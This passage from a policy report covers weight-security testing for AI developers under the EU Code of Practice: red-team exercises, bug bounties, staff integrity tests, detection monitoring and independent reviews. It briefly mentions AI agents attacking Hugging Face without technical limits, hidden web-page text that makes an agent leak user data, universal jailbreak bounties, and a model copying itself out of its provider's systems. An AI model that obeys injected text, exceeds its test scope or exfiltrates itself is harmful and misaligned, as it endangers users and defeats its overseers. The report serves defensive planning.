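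The European Commission also requires an external team to have, at minimum, a manager with five years' experience in this kind of testing, two more testers with two years each, and five earlier assignments between them. The tester or testing company must supply five references and carry insurance against negligence and misconduct. The Code sets no qualifications for people who test a provider's security, so an AI developer could reasonably adopt these numbers as a minimum.

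The last choice is where the testers start. Testers who start outside the company test the whole chain of defences, but may spend three months at the perimeter and learn nothing about the defences behind it. In an "assumed breach" test, testers begin with a working account or laptop and spend all their time on the inner defences. Signatories have a particular reason to include this option because their Security Goal must cover insiders, who already have accounts.

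TIBER-EU combines the two approaches. The testers start outside, and if they are stuck at an agreed deadline, the control team gives them a "leg-up", such as network access or information about a target. The ECB justifies leg-ups on the grounds that real attackers may prepare for months without legal or ethical limits. The control team may not give access to the flag itself or switch off a security control as a leg-up.

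The report has to record any leg-ups, because the result means little without them. Suppose that Corvane's testers fail to get in for six weeks, receive a researcher's laptop, and two days later open a session on a server that holds the weights. Corvane has learned that its outer defences held against this team for six weeks, and that after one stolen laptop only the controls on exporting files would protect C3. Its managers might summarise this as "the testers needed our help", and a journalist might write that the testers reached the weights. Both summaries would be true but incomplete.

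### The attack and physical entry

In finance, the attack lasts at least 12 weeks, and the testers meet weekly with the control team and the test manager. The testers log everything they do. The control team can stop the test at any time if it might damage a system, and may repair a critical weakness without waiting for the report. If the testers come across a real intruder, the control team can suspend the exercise.

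The test can continue even if the defenders catch the testers. The control team can propose a way to continue in secret, and as a last resort the testers and defenders can work through the remaining steps together. Working together is less realistic, but the company usually learns more from it than from ending the test early.

An AI developer that adopts TIBER-EU, the financial sector's testing framework, has to change one part of it. TIBER-EU allows scenarios in which testers enter a building to reach the network or plant a device, but it doesn't require them. The Code's objective explicitly includes physical access, so a developer that did only the minimum under TIBER-EU could complete a 15-month exercise without testing the physical half of the objective.

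The developer can make physical entry part of the network attack or test it separately. In a combined attack, the person who gets into the office gives the other testers a way onto the network, as a real group might, but the test usually covers one building. Separate tests can cover every site, as Corvane's do. This is useful because one site's result is weak evidence about another with different guards and a different landlord.

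Physical tests also need more preparation, because a misunderstanding can get a tester hurt or arrested. The company should get written consent from the building's owner or operator. The testers should carry proof of permission and the phone number of someone in the control team who will answer at any hour, and they should stop as soon as a guard physically intervenes. If a data-centre operator refuses the test, the provider should record the site as a known gap in its testing.

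The Code's default measures also include regular inspections of sensitive sites for unauthorised people and devices. The control team can test these inspections without a break-in by leaving a harmless, marked device in a server room and checking whether inspectors find it the next time.

### Detection, report, repair and retest

When the attack is over, the control team tells the defenders about it. The testers have four weeks to write a report on which flags they reached, which routes worked or failed, what help they got, and the root cause of each success. The defenders have ten weeks from the end of the attack to write their own report, covering each of the testers' steps and giving the log entries for the ones they detected.

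Together, the two reports show how long the testers were inside before anyone noticed. This is one of the most important results for Corvane because its last sub-claim is that the security team cuts off a bulk transfer in time. A detection should count only if someone acted on it. An alert that nobody opened until the testers' report arrived should be recorded as a step the defenders missed, even though the software worked.

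Both sides then replay the attack together and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. The bank writes a repair plan that lists each weakness with its remedy, priority, expected completion date, the person responsible and the risk of leaving it unfixed. The testers remove their tools, delete the passwords they collected and tell the company which accounts they got into, because anything they miss leaves a gap in its defences.

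In finance, the authority attests the test once it has approved the repair plan, so a bank can hold an attestation before it has finished its repairs. The main steps of the TIBER-EU framework also don't include retesting each repair. AI developers shouldn't copy this approach, because a weakness they only believe they have fixed may still let a thief in.

The quickest retest is to have the same testers try the same route again. If they fail, the company has closed that route, though it may not have fixed the cause. For example, if the testers got in through the account of someone who left two years ago, disabling the account blocks that route, but there may be 30 more like it. The retest should then look for any account that is still active after its owner has left. For a serious finding, it is worth paying a second team that hasn't seen the first report, because the original testers will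 tend to look where they looked before. The finding should stay open in the company's records until a retest fails to reproduce the problem.

### What the authorities see and attest

Financial authorities follow the exercise through its internal documents. For the largest banks, the authority is the ECB, which has adopted TIBER-EU for them, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ECB issues TIBER-EU SSM implementation guide* (2025). The authority's test manager sees the scope, the threat intelligence, the attack plan, both reports, the summary and the repair plan, although the authority can ask for versions without sensitive details such as machine names. The test manager can also invalidate a test, for example if someone has compromised its secrecy or there are strong signs of foul play.

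The European Commission strongly encourages authorities not to let anyone manage a firm's test while also supervising the firm. The firm has less reason to hide a weakness from a test manager who won't use it against the firm as its supervisor.

The attestation gives the dates, the length of the attack, the functions in scope and those the testers never reached, whether the testers were internal, whether they met the required standards, and which documents the authority examined. It doesn't have to include the result, so a bank can receive the same attestation whether its testers captured every flag or none. The ECB states that the test has no pass or fail, and calls such tests "snapshots rather than comprehensive assessments".

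Even in the EU's most developed system for this kind of testing, the authority vouches for the test, not for the bank's defences. That is still very useful to outside readers, who otherwise have to take the company's word that the testers were competent, the scope was honest and the defenders didn't know about the test. Currently, no authority confirms these things for an AI developer's red-team report.

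### What an AI developer could take over

Most of the TIBER-EU procedure could carry over to AI developers, including outside threat intelligence, flags, a small control team, logged leg-ups and paired reports. Companies of any size can use the framework, including those outside banking, and national or EU authorities can adopt it. A developer could follow it today but would get no attestation, because only an authority that has adopted the framework can issue one. To take on that role, the AI Office would need a test manager and a deputy for each test, which seems manageable with so few providers.

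Other parts fit AI developers badly. DORA's tests protect a bank's services, so a bank's scenarios must cover attacks on the availability and integrity of its systems as well as on confidentiality. For a developer protecting weights, confidentiality matters most, because the theft of weights can't be undone, while a day's outage is a commercial problem. Integrity still deserves a scenario, because the Code lists sabotage of a model's training among insider threats.

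The testing effort is also too small to match the attacker described in the Code. The smallest team that DORA allows, three people, puts in 36 person-weeks over 12 weeks, about a fifth of what the criminal group could. A developer could hire more testers, run the attack for longer or give them leg-ups earlier, and should state which of these it did.

The testers are another risk. A team that has found a route to a bank's payment system holds dangerous knowledge, but the bank can change its systems before much harm is done. A team that has found a route to a frontier model's weights is a valuable target for thieves. TIBER-EU contracts should hold testers to security standards at least as strict as the client's, which a small testing company may struggle to meet when the client is a leading AI developer. The developer might require testers to work only on its machines and take nothing off-site.

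A developer may train several generations of models in three years, so a three-year interval is also hard to reconcile with the Code's word "frequent". It would help to run smaller exercises between the large ones, each covering one or two claims in the assurance case.

### How much a failed attack proves

When testers capture a flag, the provider knows that the security claim being tested was false on that day, but it learns less than most people expect when they fail.

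Suppose testers make n attempts and all of them fail. If the attempts are independent and each has the same chance p of success, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05, the usual threshold, gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is the 95 per cent upper bound on the chance of success. If p were any higher, n failures in a row would have less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. The true chance of success may be much lower than this bound.

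| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

If all three attack scenarios in a TIBER-EU test fail, the result is still compatible with a 63 per cent chance that the next attempt succeeds. Few companies will ever pay for 59 full exercises.

The bound also covers only a single attempt, and real attackers can try again. Over m attempts, the upper bound on the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.05^(m/n). After ten failed attempts by testers, this bound is 45 per cent for an attacker who tries twice and 95 per cent for one who tries ten times, so a clean record gives almost no assurance against an attacker who tries as often as the testers did.

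Real exercises support even weaker conclusions because their attempts are not independent. Five attempts by one team in one month may all fail because the same alert engineer was on the night shift, in which case they provide little more evidence than one attempt. Attempts spread over several years are less dependent on each other, but the network changes between them, so older results may not apply to the current network. The bound also applies only to attackers with about the same skill and time as the testers.

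A provider can get more from the same budget by testing in stages. Suppose that five attempts from outside all fail to get in, and five that start from an assumed breach all fail to reach the weights. With a slightly stricter confidence bound for each stage (97.5 per cent), the chance of success is at most 52 per cent per stage, and so at most 27 per cent for the whole route. Ten failed attempts at the whole route would give almost the same bound, 26 per cent, but each staged attempt covers only half the route. The calculation assumes that the testers' starting point inside is at least as good as the one a real intruder would reach.

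Some controls are easy to test many times. Corvane could run 59 unannounced transfers of its decoy file in a few weeks, varying the route, size and time of day. If the security team stopped all of them in time, Corvane would have decent evidence that the team stops transfers of those kinds, provided the team had not learned about the tests partway through.

For everything else, the reason an attack failed matters more than the number of failed attacks. Testers who report that every route they found ended at a system needing a second person's approval, and that they could not get around that step, provide much stronger evidence than testers who report that they ran out of time. A reader can ask whether other attackers would meet the same obstacle. Providers should ask their testers to explain each failure as carefully as each success.

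### When the attacker uses AI

The criminal group in the Code can spend some of its money on AI models. The Code's "cyber offence" risk, which every signatory has to assess for its own models, includes automated vulnerability discovery, automatically generated attack code and attacks at larger scale. A signatory should therefore already have some idea of how much its models would help someone break into a company like itself. If it reports to the AI Office that a model gives attackers a large advantage, it would be inconsistent to test its own network with a team that doesn't use one. Providers are also well placed to run such tests because they have their newest models before any criminal does.

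AI can also make it easy to try many times. If each independent attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, a human team that tries five times will probably fail, but software that tries 299 times has a 95 per cent chance of getting in at least once. Testers can also use AI to make many more attempts, but those attempts are far from independent because copies of one model are likely to miss the same things. Using several different models, along with human testers who look where the models didn't, would give a more varied record of attempts.

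AI agents used as testers need technical limits. Human testers can be held to a contract that forbids attacks on outside systems, because they understand it and can lose their jobs or be sued if they break it. The attack by AI agents on Hugging Face shows what can happen when agents have no effective technical limits. A provider should start its agents on a replica with no connection to the outside world. If it later lets them into the live network, it should block every route out of the agreed scope, log each action and give someone the means to stop the test at once.

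AI also makes test results go out of date faster. A failed attack is evidence only about attackers with the tools the testers had. If a much more capable model comes out two months later, attackers may be able to carry out attacks that the testers could not. A red-team report should therefore name the models and tools the team used, with versions and dates, and describe how much the team relied on them. The provider can also save any AI-run attacks and repeat them with a newer model, at a fraction of the cost of another 12-week exercise.

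## Bug bounties, staff integrity tests and monitoring

Corvane, the invented provider, might run one full red-team exercise a year. Between exercises, it can gather cheaper evidence under objectives (3) to (7) of Appendix 4.5 by inviting outsiders to find and report flaws, testing its staff, and having a security team monitor the network. Each of these covers only a small part of the claim that nobody can copy the weights. They also tend to produce counts, such as 200 bug reports or 95 per cent of devices monitored, which can look impressive even if the servers that hold the weights are badly protected.

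### How a bug bounty works

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, and the unpaid version is usually called a vulnerability disclosure programme. Objective (3) makes "competitive" bounties the default for "public-facing endpoints", meaning the websites and interfaces that anyone on the internet can reach. Samwald and colleagues don't define "competitive", but it probably means that the rewards should be high enough to attract good researchers.

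A bug bounty's scope sets out what researchers may attack and which flaws earn money. Under its May 2026 policy, Anthropic pays for flaws in its infrastructure and code, but excludes physical intrusion, social engineering (tricking staff), anything involving an insider, and the hijacking of outside code that its products depend on. xAI also excludes physical and social attacks, and Google asks researchers not to enter its offices without permission. These exclusions are reasonable, since no company wants strangers phishing its employees, but they rule out many of the routes a thief would use.

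Rewards usually rise with the severity of the flaw. xAI pays $250 to $750 for a minor flaw and $10,000 to $20,000 for a critical one. OpenAI raised its top reward from $20,000 to $100,000 (*Security on the Path to AGI*, 2025). The criminal group described in the Code can spend EUR 1 million on one operation, so a researcher who found a way to steal the weights could probably sell it for far more than any of these rewards. A bounty therefore depends on researchers who wouldn't sell. Raising the reward mainly increases how many of them take part and how long they look.

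Triage means checking each report, rating its severity and passing it to someone who can fix the flaw. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a flaw, and may reject false reports that come from automated scanners or AI. Rejecting false reports matters more now that anyone can generate a plausible but wrong one in seconds. Triage also affects who keeps taking part. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) cites earlier research in which bounty hunters complained of slow replies and disputes over severity. If good researchers give up, the number of reports falls even though the product is no safer.

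Researchers also need legal protection, because breaking into someone else's system can be a crime even with good intentions. A "safe harbour" clause is the company's promise not to take legal action against people who follow its rules. Anthropic and OpenAI offer one, although Anthropic reserves the right to decide who acted in good faith. xAI's published rules contain no such promise, and they cap the damages xAI would owe a participant at $200. Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI companies and found safe harbour clauses in 67 per cent of the disclosure policies that mentioned AI flaws, but in only 18 per cent of the others. These clauses bind only the company that wrote them, so a public prosecutor can ignore them.

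### Why a bounty says little about the weights

An attacker normally needs several steps to get from the public interface to a model's weights, and bug bounty rules stop researchers at the first. Anthropic tells them to go no further than they need to prove a flaw, and not to download or keep any data. A researcher who finds a faulty web page must therefore report it without checking whether it leads to the weights. That is the right rule for outsiders testing a live system, but it means the bounty programme does not test the rest of the route.

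Some programmes do mention weights. Google rewards attacks that steal "complete, detailed, and confidential model parameters", according to an undated essay, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*. A method that extracts a tenth of a model might therefore not qualify, though Corvane would count it as a loss. The reward is up to $5,000, compared with $20,000 for making one of Google's main AI products take a harmful action, according to McDade (2025), *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*. In a version of its rules that still shows the old $20,000 cap, OpenAI mentions weights only to offer rewards, in "very limited cases", for academic research on their disclosure.

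A bounty programme that rewards few reports is also hard to interpret. The essay counted six rewarded reports in OpenAI's bounty for AI safety problems, with recent payments averaging $250, the minimum. Its author thought the most likely explanation was that the systems were robust, but also considered that too few people may have known about the programme or that OpenAI may have accepted too few reports. OpenAI's older bounty for security flaws rewarded 209 reports in its first two years, or about nine a month, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Increases Bug Bounty Payout to $100,000 Max*. That shows people were looking and OpenAI was paying, but not how many flaws they missed.

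A provider can estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered by comparing two searches. Suppose Corvane's engineers and a group of bounty researchers separately examine a test copy of a new public interface for two weeks. The engineers find 30 flaws and the researchers find 20, with 12 on both lists. The researchers found 12 of the engineers' 30, or 40 per cent. If they found the same share of all the flaws, the total is 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. The two lists contain 38 different flaws, so about 12 are still undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both groups will tend to find the easy flaws and miss the same hard ones.

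### Bounties for jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example so that it answers questions about biological weapons. Some companies pay for jailbreaks too, but the results are evidence about the safety measures in Commitment 5, not about security, because a company with a filter that nobody can beat could still have poorly secured servers.

Security bounty policies that mention jailbreaks usually exclude them. Piao and colleagues found that only three of 11 such policies accepted jailbreaks, while nine of the ten that mentioned model extraction (stealing a model, often through its own interface) accepted it. OpenAI explains the exclusion by saying that model safety problems aren't separate bugs that engineers can fix one at a time.

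Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) and OpenAI's Bio Bounty Program (2026) pay for "universal" jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of requests. Both choose participants by application and make them sign non-disclosure agreements, so outsiders can't see the findings. Google doesn't pay for jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Mistral has a disclosure programme for security flaws, but its contact page mentions no reward. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) listed no bounty for model flaws at the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and only privacy and security bounties at Meta.

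| Provider | Security flaws | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public bounty; no general reward table in the policy of May 2026 | Up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak on biological threats |
| OpenAI | Public bounty, up to $100,000 | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak on biological risks |
| Google | Public bounty for AI products, up to $20,000 before bonuses | No reward, but Google encourages reports |
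| xAI | Public bounty, $250 to $20,000 | Reports go to a separate address; no reward mentioned |
| Mistral AI | Disclosure programme; no reward mentioned | None mentioned |
| Meta | Bounty for privacy and security flaws (July 2025) | None (July 2025) |

Jailbreak programmes change often. Anthropic, for example, has also opened a channel for jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities, without announcing a reward.

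The public Safety Bug Bounty that OpenAI (2026) opened in March 2026 falls between the two kinds. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks but covers attacks on AI agents, such as hidden text on a web page that makes an agent leak its user's data. The attack must work at least half the time. The top reward is $7,500, according to a news aggregator's summary, Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. If a provider's staff use similar agents on internal systems, such hidden text could be a route to the weights. The bounty covers OpenAI's products, so a provider would have to test its internal agents separately.

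### Checking that outsiders can report a problem

Objective (5) also serves people who weren't looking for flaws or money. A customer who notices strange behaviour, or a supplier who sees part of a model for sale, needs a secure way to reach someone who can act. OpenAI's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* asks people to report security incidents in encrypted form. xAI lists its contact addresses in a "security.txt" file, a standard format for websites. The file has an expiry date so that readers know whether to trust the addresses, and one version of xAI's file expired on 7 June 2026.

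These channels usually work by coordinated disclosure. The finder reports a flaw privately, the company confirms and repairs it, and the two agree on when to publish. Most disagreements are over timing. OpenAI aims to let researchers publish within 90 days of a report. Anthropic supports publication but asks researchers to wait for its written confirmation and sets no final date, so a slow repair could keep a finding secret indefinitely. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days. Piao and colleagues found response commitments like this in 65 per cent of the policies that mentioned AI flaws and 31 per cent of the others. They also found that 36 per cent of all the companies had no reporting channel, compared with 8 per cent of those that provide models.

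Corvane can check whether anyone reads the reports sent to its address by asking an outsider to send a few realistic ones without warning its security team. One could arrive on a Saturday night, and another could go to the press office, since a worried stranger may not find the right form. Corvane should measure how long each report takes to get a reply from a person and how long it takes to reach someone who can shut down a system.

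For real flaws it should also record the time to repair, from when the report arrived until a retest no longer finds the flaw. If the clock starts only after triage, reports can wait in a queue for weeks without affecting the figures. The slowest cases matter as well as the median, because the median can be nine days even if one critical flaw stayed open for five months.

### Testing the integrity of staff

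Objective (4) calls for "periodic personnel integrity testing", which Samwald and colleagues don't define. Appendix 4.4 already has a separate measure for background checks on people with access to unreleased weights, so integrity testing should go further. It could include repeated checks for new debts or undisclosed outside interests, or marked documents that reveal who leaked them. It could also include staged situations, in which an actor offers an employee money for a password or a supposed colleague asks them to skip an approval step. Red-team contracts usually forbid bribery, so a staged offer may be the only way to test how staff respond to a bribe. Employment, privacy and criminal law differ between member states and may forbid some of these tests, so a provider needs legal advice before starting.

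A staged offer can show whether an employee refuses, whether they report it and how the company responds. The last two are often more useful. If ten people refuse a bribe and only two of them report it, Corvane has learned that a real recruiter could approach most of its staff without its security team finding out. It can fix that with training and a simple way to report.

The test is much weaker evidence of loyalty. Suppose 200 people at Corvane have access a thief could use, and the company makes a staged offer to 20 of them, chosen at random. All 20 refuse. At the 95 per cent confidence level, as many as 26 of the 200 could still be willing to accept. A thief needs only one of them, or two if each export requires a second person's approval. Some of the 20 may have refused because they suspected a test, and more people will suspect one next time because colleagues talk to each other.

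Infrequent testing makes this worse, because people change. An employee can run into debt, fall out with a manager or come under pressure from a foreign government the week after passing a test. If Corvane tests everyone once a year on a fixed date, someone who turns against it at a random moment has six months on average before the next test, while copying the weights could take an afternoon. A planted spy who knows the date can behave well that week. Corvane could instead test a randomly chosen twelfth of its staff each month, so that nobody could predict their next test, but each person would then wait about a year for it on average. Testing often enough to catch people before they could act would take far more tests than most workplaces would tolerate.

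Corvane should therefore rely more on controls that work even when an employee is disloyal, such as the second approval, and test those controls often. Integrity tests also can't cover the other kind of insider threat in the Code, a model that copies itself out of the provider's systems.

### Detection tools and the people who watch them

Objective (6) is for providers to install endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, an intrusion detection system (IDS), or both on "all networks and devices". EDR software runs on a laptop or server, records what programs do, and raises an alert or isolates the machine when the activity looks like an attack. "Endpoint" here means a device, whereas in objective (3) it means a public interface. An IDS usually monitors network traffic and compares it with known attack patterns or normal activity.

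Endpoint detection and response (EDR) can monitor activity inside a machine, but only if it is installed there. An intrusion detection system (IDS) can detect traffic from a device that nobody knew about, but encryption may hide the traffic's contents. The Code allows "EDR and/or IDS", so a provider could install only an IDS and still meet the default for objective (6). However, the default for objective (7) is a security team that monitors EDR alerts, so a provider without EDR would need to explain what its team monitors instead.

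Engineers can test the tools by replaying known attack behaviour, such as copying a password store, creating a hidden administrator account or sending a large file to an unfamiliar address. Software can run dozens of these harmless imitations in a day. For each one, the provider records whether a tool raised an alert, whether a person acted on it, and how long it took to detect the attack and then cut the attacker off. The alerts should enter the normal queue unlabelled, because a team that knows which ones are tests will open them first.

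Suppose Corvane has 4,000 devices in its inventory and EDR on 3,800 of them, or 95 per cent. The other 200 include all 60 servers that hold C3's weights, because their engineers worried that EDR would slow training. Corvane replays 40 attacks on devices with EDR, then the same 40 on the servers that hold the weights.

C3 takes up two terabytes, so the tenth that Corvane has promised to protect is 200 gigabytes. A thief would need about 27 minutes to take that much over a connection of one gigabit per second.

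| Result | Devices with EDR | Servers that hold C3 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks replayed | 40 | 40 |
| A tool raised an alert | 34 (85%) | 0 |
| The security team cut off the attacker | 30 (75%) | 0 |
| The team did so within 27 minutes | 18 (45%) | 0 |

Corvane could truthfully report that it monitors 95 per cent of its devices and detects 85 per cent of attacks on them. Yet it would have stopped fewer than half of those attacks in time, and none that began on the machines its claim covers, which are unmonitored. An attacker would probably have to cross some monitored devices to reach those machines, giving the team other chances to notice, but a corrupt administrator who logs in directly would cross very few.

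Installing EDR on the 60 servers would close Corvane's most important gap but raise its coverage only from 95 to 96.5 per cent, so it should report the weight servers separately. The percentage also counts only devices on the inventory, so a forgotten research cluster would not lower it.

Slowing a theft is sometimes easier than improving detection. If Corvane limits the servers' outgoing connection to 100 megabits per second, the thief needs almost four and a half hours instead of 27 minutes. If the team's slower responses all took less than that, it would have stopped 30 of the 40 attacks in time instead of 18. The limit doesn't help against the ten attacks that the team never cut off, or against any attack on servers that raise no alert.

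False alarms limit what the team can investigate. A tool that raised an alert for every file transfer would detect every theft, but nobody could read all the alerts. If Corvane has ten analysts who can each check 30 alerts a day and its tools raise 1,000, the team leaves 700 unread. Corvane should report the number of unread alerts alongside the detection rate, because engineers can improve one by making the other worse. The team also needs the authority to disconnect a server at any hour without waiting for a manager, and the simplest way to check this is to run a drill at three in the morning.

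Replays test only whether monitoring detects known behaviour, and attackers can buy many of the same detection products and practise against them. How long red-team testers stay inside the network before anyone notices is better evidence of how well a provider would detect skilled intruders, but providers get this evidence far less often.

Few of these figures are public. In its 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that the security firm SpecterOps continuously simulates attacks on its corporate, cloud and production systems, and that its own AI agents help to detect threats. It didn't publish how many of the simulated attacks its team caught or how quickly. Withholding these results is reasonable because a list of missed attacks would help a thief, but it leaves outsiders without a measure of how well the defences work.

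## Independent security reviews

A provider usually plans its own security tests, reads the results and decides which of them to publish. In an independent external security review, an outside party reads the provider's documents, questions its staff, checks its records and judges whether its protection meets the Security Goal. Unlike a red team, the reviewers don't have to break in. At Corvane, the invented provider, they would assess whether the red team's report, the staff tests and the monitoring figures together support the claim that a criminal group can't copy the weights of C3.

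Objective (1) of Appendix 4.5 covers independent security reviews. It is the only one of the seven objectives that a provider can set aside by deciding that its own staff are skilled enough.

### When the Code calls for an outsider

Objective (1) applies only "if internal expertise is inadequate". Samwald and colleagues don't define adequate expertise or name anyone to judge it, so the provider decides whether its own expertise is adequate.

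The condition is hard to meet because it requires the ability to validate security measures, meaning to establish that they work. A company can employ 300 excellent engineers to build and run its defences and have nobody skilled at attacking or auditing them. The expertise also has to fit the Security Goal. A team that can judge whether criminals would get in may be unable to judge whether a foreign intelligence service would. The recitals support this reading, since signatories accept there that they should interpret every measure in light of its purpose of assessing and mitigating systemic risk.

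A provider also can't easily tell from internal evidence alone whether its expertise is adequate. Corvane could ask an engineer outside the security team to plant 20 weaknesses in a test copy of the network, such as an account with too many powers or a route to storage that nobody logs. If its internal reviewers find 11, they clearly need help. If they find 19, Corvane has good evidence that they can find the kinds of weaknesses its own staff think of, but no evidence about other kinds. An external review would let Corvane compare its reviewers' findings with those of outsiders, which is a good reason to commission at least one before deciding that none is necessary.

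The Code treats the evaluation of models quite differently.

| | External model evaluation (Appendix 3.5) | External security review (Appendix 4.5) |
|---|---|---|
| When the provider needs an outsider | Always, unless an exception applies | Only if its own expertise is inadequate |
| Grounds for going without | The model is similar to, or safer than, one with acceptable risk; or an early search found no qualified evaluator | The provider judges its own expertise adequate, or reviews not appropriate |
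| Proof of a search | For example, a public call open for 20 business days | None |
| Outsider's qualifications | Expertise in the risk, experience of model evaluation, sound information security | Independence only |
| Access and time | Adequate access, information and time, usually at least 20 business days | Not specified |
| Explanation for going without | A justification in the Model Report | None specified |

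If a provider searches for model evaluators but can't find any, it must also allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risk is acceptable. A provider that skips external security review has no equivalent duty, although its general safety margin should cover doubts about whether its security works. It also doesn't have to justify an alternative measure, because it has judged that the objective doesn't apply.

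The judgement is still a key decision that signatories must keep track of under Measure 10.1. A careful provider will record who judged the expertise adequate, against which attackers and on what evidence. The head of security shouldn't make this judgement, because they would be assessing their own team.

### The argument over the lighter rule

Samwald and colleagues don't explain in the chapter why security has the lighter rule, but there are reasonable arguments for it.

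One problem with independent security reviews is keeping the findings secret. A thorough review ends in a document that lists the company's weaknesses, which a thief would pay for. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) write that outsourcing the whole job requires the widest sharing of sensitive information, which they treat as a main drawback. They add that it may be impracticable for developers whose models carry an extreme risk of misuse.

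Reviewers could also give an attacker a new way in, and the size of this risk depends on how they work. Corvane already has 200 people with access that a thief could use, so four reviewers working on Corvane's machines under the same controls would raise that number by 2 per cent. Letting the review firm keep its notes on its own servers would be much more dangerous, because the firm probably spends far less on security than Corvane does.

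The argument that there are too few qualified reviewers is a weak reason for treating security more lightly than model evaluation. Gomez and colleagues judge that audits of access controls, logging and incident response can use mature methods from ordinary IT auditing, and so depend less on scarce specialists than audits of models do. If they are right, the Code requires outside reviewers for model evaluation, where they are harder to find, but makes them optional for security. Some security work is still specialised, though, and few auditors have ever assessed the isolation of a cluster with thousands of AI chips.

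The objection to the lighter rule is that it depends on the company's assessment of itself. Gomez and colleagues write that outsiders may see purely internal assurance as "marking one's own homework", and cite surveys in which people trusted external assurance more. In *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice*, the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI welcomed the requirement for external evaluations of some models, partly because independent assessment builds wider trust that the results are objective.

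Partnership on AI's reasoning about model evaluations applies at least as well to security. Anyone with an account can probe a released model and compare the results with what the provider announced, but outsiders need the company's permission to lawfully check its data-centre doors.

Corvane's incentives are another reason for doubt. The theft of C3 could harm people who are neither its customers nor its shareholders, so Corvane has less reason to look hard for weaknesses than the public would want. The Code uses RAND's SL3 attacker as its minimum, and RAND lists external reviews one level lower, at SL2.

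The case against the lighter rule looks stronger. Secrecy justifies controlling how reviewers work, but the Code accepts a similar risk with model evaluators, who may get access to versions of a model with few or no safeguards. A provider that wants outsiders to believe its security claims should commission a review whether or not it thinks the condition applies.

### Internal audit and Measure 8.1

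Commitment 8 requires assurance, with no condition about expertise. Measure 8.1 divides responsibility for managing systemic risk into four parts: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. At Corvane, a board committee might oversee the work, the head of research would own the risks, a chief risk officer would monitor them, and the head of internal audit would tell the board whether all of this, including security, was adequate.

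Samwald and colleagues also describe an arrangement that lets a signatory presume it has fulfilled Measure 8.1 of the Code. For assurance, the signatory assigns responsibility to a suitable party, such as a chief audit executive or a sub-committee, supported by an internal audit function "or equivalent" and by external assurance "as appropriate". In a small or medium-sized company, the board can instead periodically assess the measures itself. The presumption covers only Measure 8.1 and is separate from the legal presumption that comes with a harmonised standard.

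The executive who monitors risk must not also run research or product development, but no such ban expressly applies to the person who provides assurance. A provider could give that role to its head of security, who would then report to the board on their own work.

Internal audit exists to avoid this problem. Internal auditors work for the company but report directly to the board, and they examine work they didn't do themselves. Listed companies, banks and public bodies commonly have them. Gomez and colleagues, who wrote their paper to inform guidance on Commitment 8, distinguish audits of the model, of the systems around it and of the company's governance. Audits of how the weights are protected belong to the second group. A governance audit could find that the right committee approved every security decision without showing that any of the defences work.

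They also compare three ways of staffing the function:

| Staffing | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Employees only | They know the company and work inside its protected systems | Outsiders may not believe them, and some may have helped build what they audit |
| Employees with outside specialists | Outsiders add skill and credibility, while employees can handle the most sensitive material | Responsibility for a finding can become unclear |
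| An outside firm only | Quick to set up, with established methods | Sensitive material leaves the company, and the firm may know little about AI |

Gomez and colleagues favour the mixed arrangement, with a chief audit executive inside the company who can bring in outsiders as its models become more capable. A company can also change its arrangement over time. The British bank Monzo outsourced its whole audit function in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024.

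The mixed arrangement suits Corvane, but Corvane still needs to ask whether an external review is necessary. Internal auditors could give it the expertise that objective (1) refers to, strengthening its argument for skipping outside validation, but they would still depend on Corvane for their salaries.

The European Commission's October 2026 report on Commitment 8 concentrates on Measure 8.1 because that measure most needs clarification. It interprets the measures by their wording, context and purpose, compares them with good practice in other safety-critical industries, and sets priorities for implementing them. It also considers *effet utile*, the principle that a rule of EU law should be read so that it has a practical effect. Although the report deals only with Commitment 8, the principle is also useful for Appendix 4.5, where objective (1) would have no practical effect if every provider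 could satisfy it by calling its own staff competent.

### Choosing a reviewer

The Code sets no qualifications for security reviewers, so the provider has to write its own. Corvane could adapt the rules that EU finance applies to red-team testers, including minimum years of experience, references and insurance. It should ask who will do the work, since a firm may assign trainees rather than the partners who attended the sales meeting. It should also borrow the requirement in Appendix 3.5 that the outsider have sound information security of its own.

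In the Code, Samwald and colleagues define an "independent external" party as one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory or its subsidiaries or associates. The party must also reach its conclusions free from the signatory's control, with contractual safeguards and suitable conflict-of-interest policies.

A provider can still pay its reviewer, as companies pay their financial auditors, but a reviewer that relies heavily on the fee is less independent. If Corvane pays EUR 500,000 for a review, that is 1 per cent of annual income for a firm that earns EUR 50 million, and half for a firm that earns EUR 1 million. The smaller firm would find it hard to deliver a damning report.

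A reviewer's ownership and earlier work also affect its independence. A security firm that belongs to a cloud company with a large stake in Corvane would probably not meet the definition. A firm that sold Corvane its monitoring software would have a reason to find that the software works. Gomez and colleagues point to the same conflict for audit firms that also sell advice or tools. They also mention a cooling-off period for employees who move from technical teams into audit, before those employees examine controls they helped design. Corvane could apply the same rule to its former employees who now work for a reviewer.

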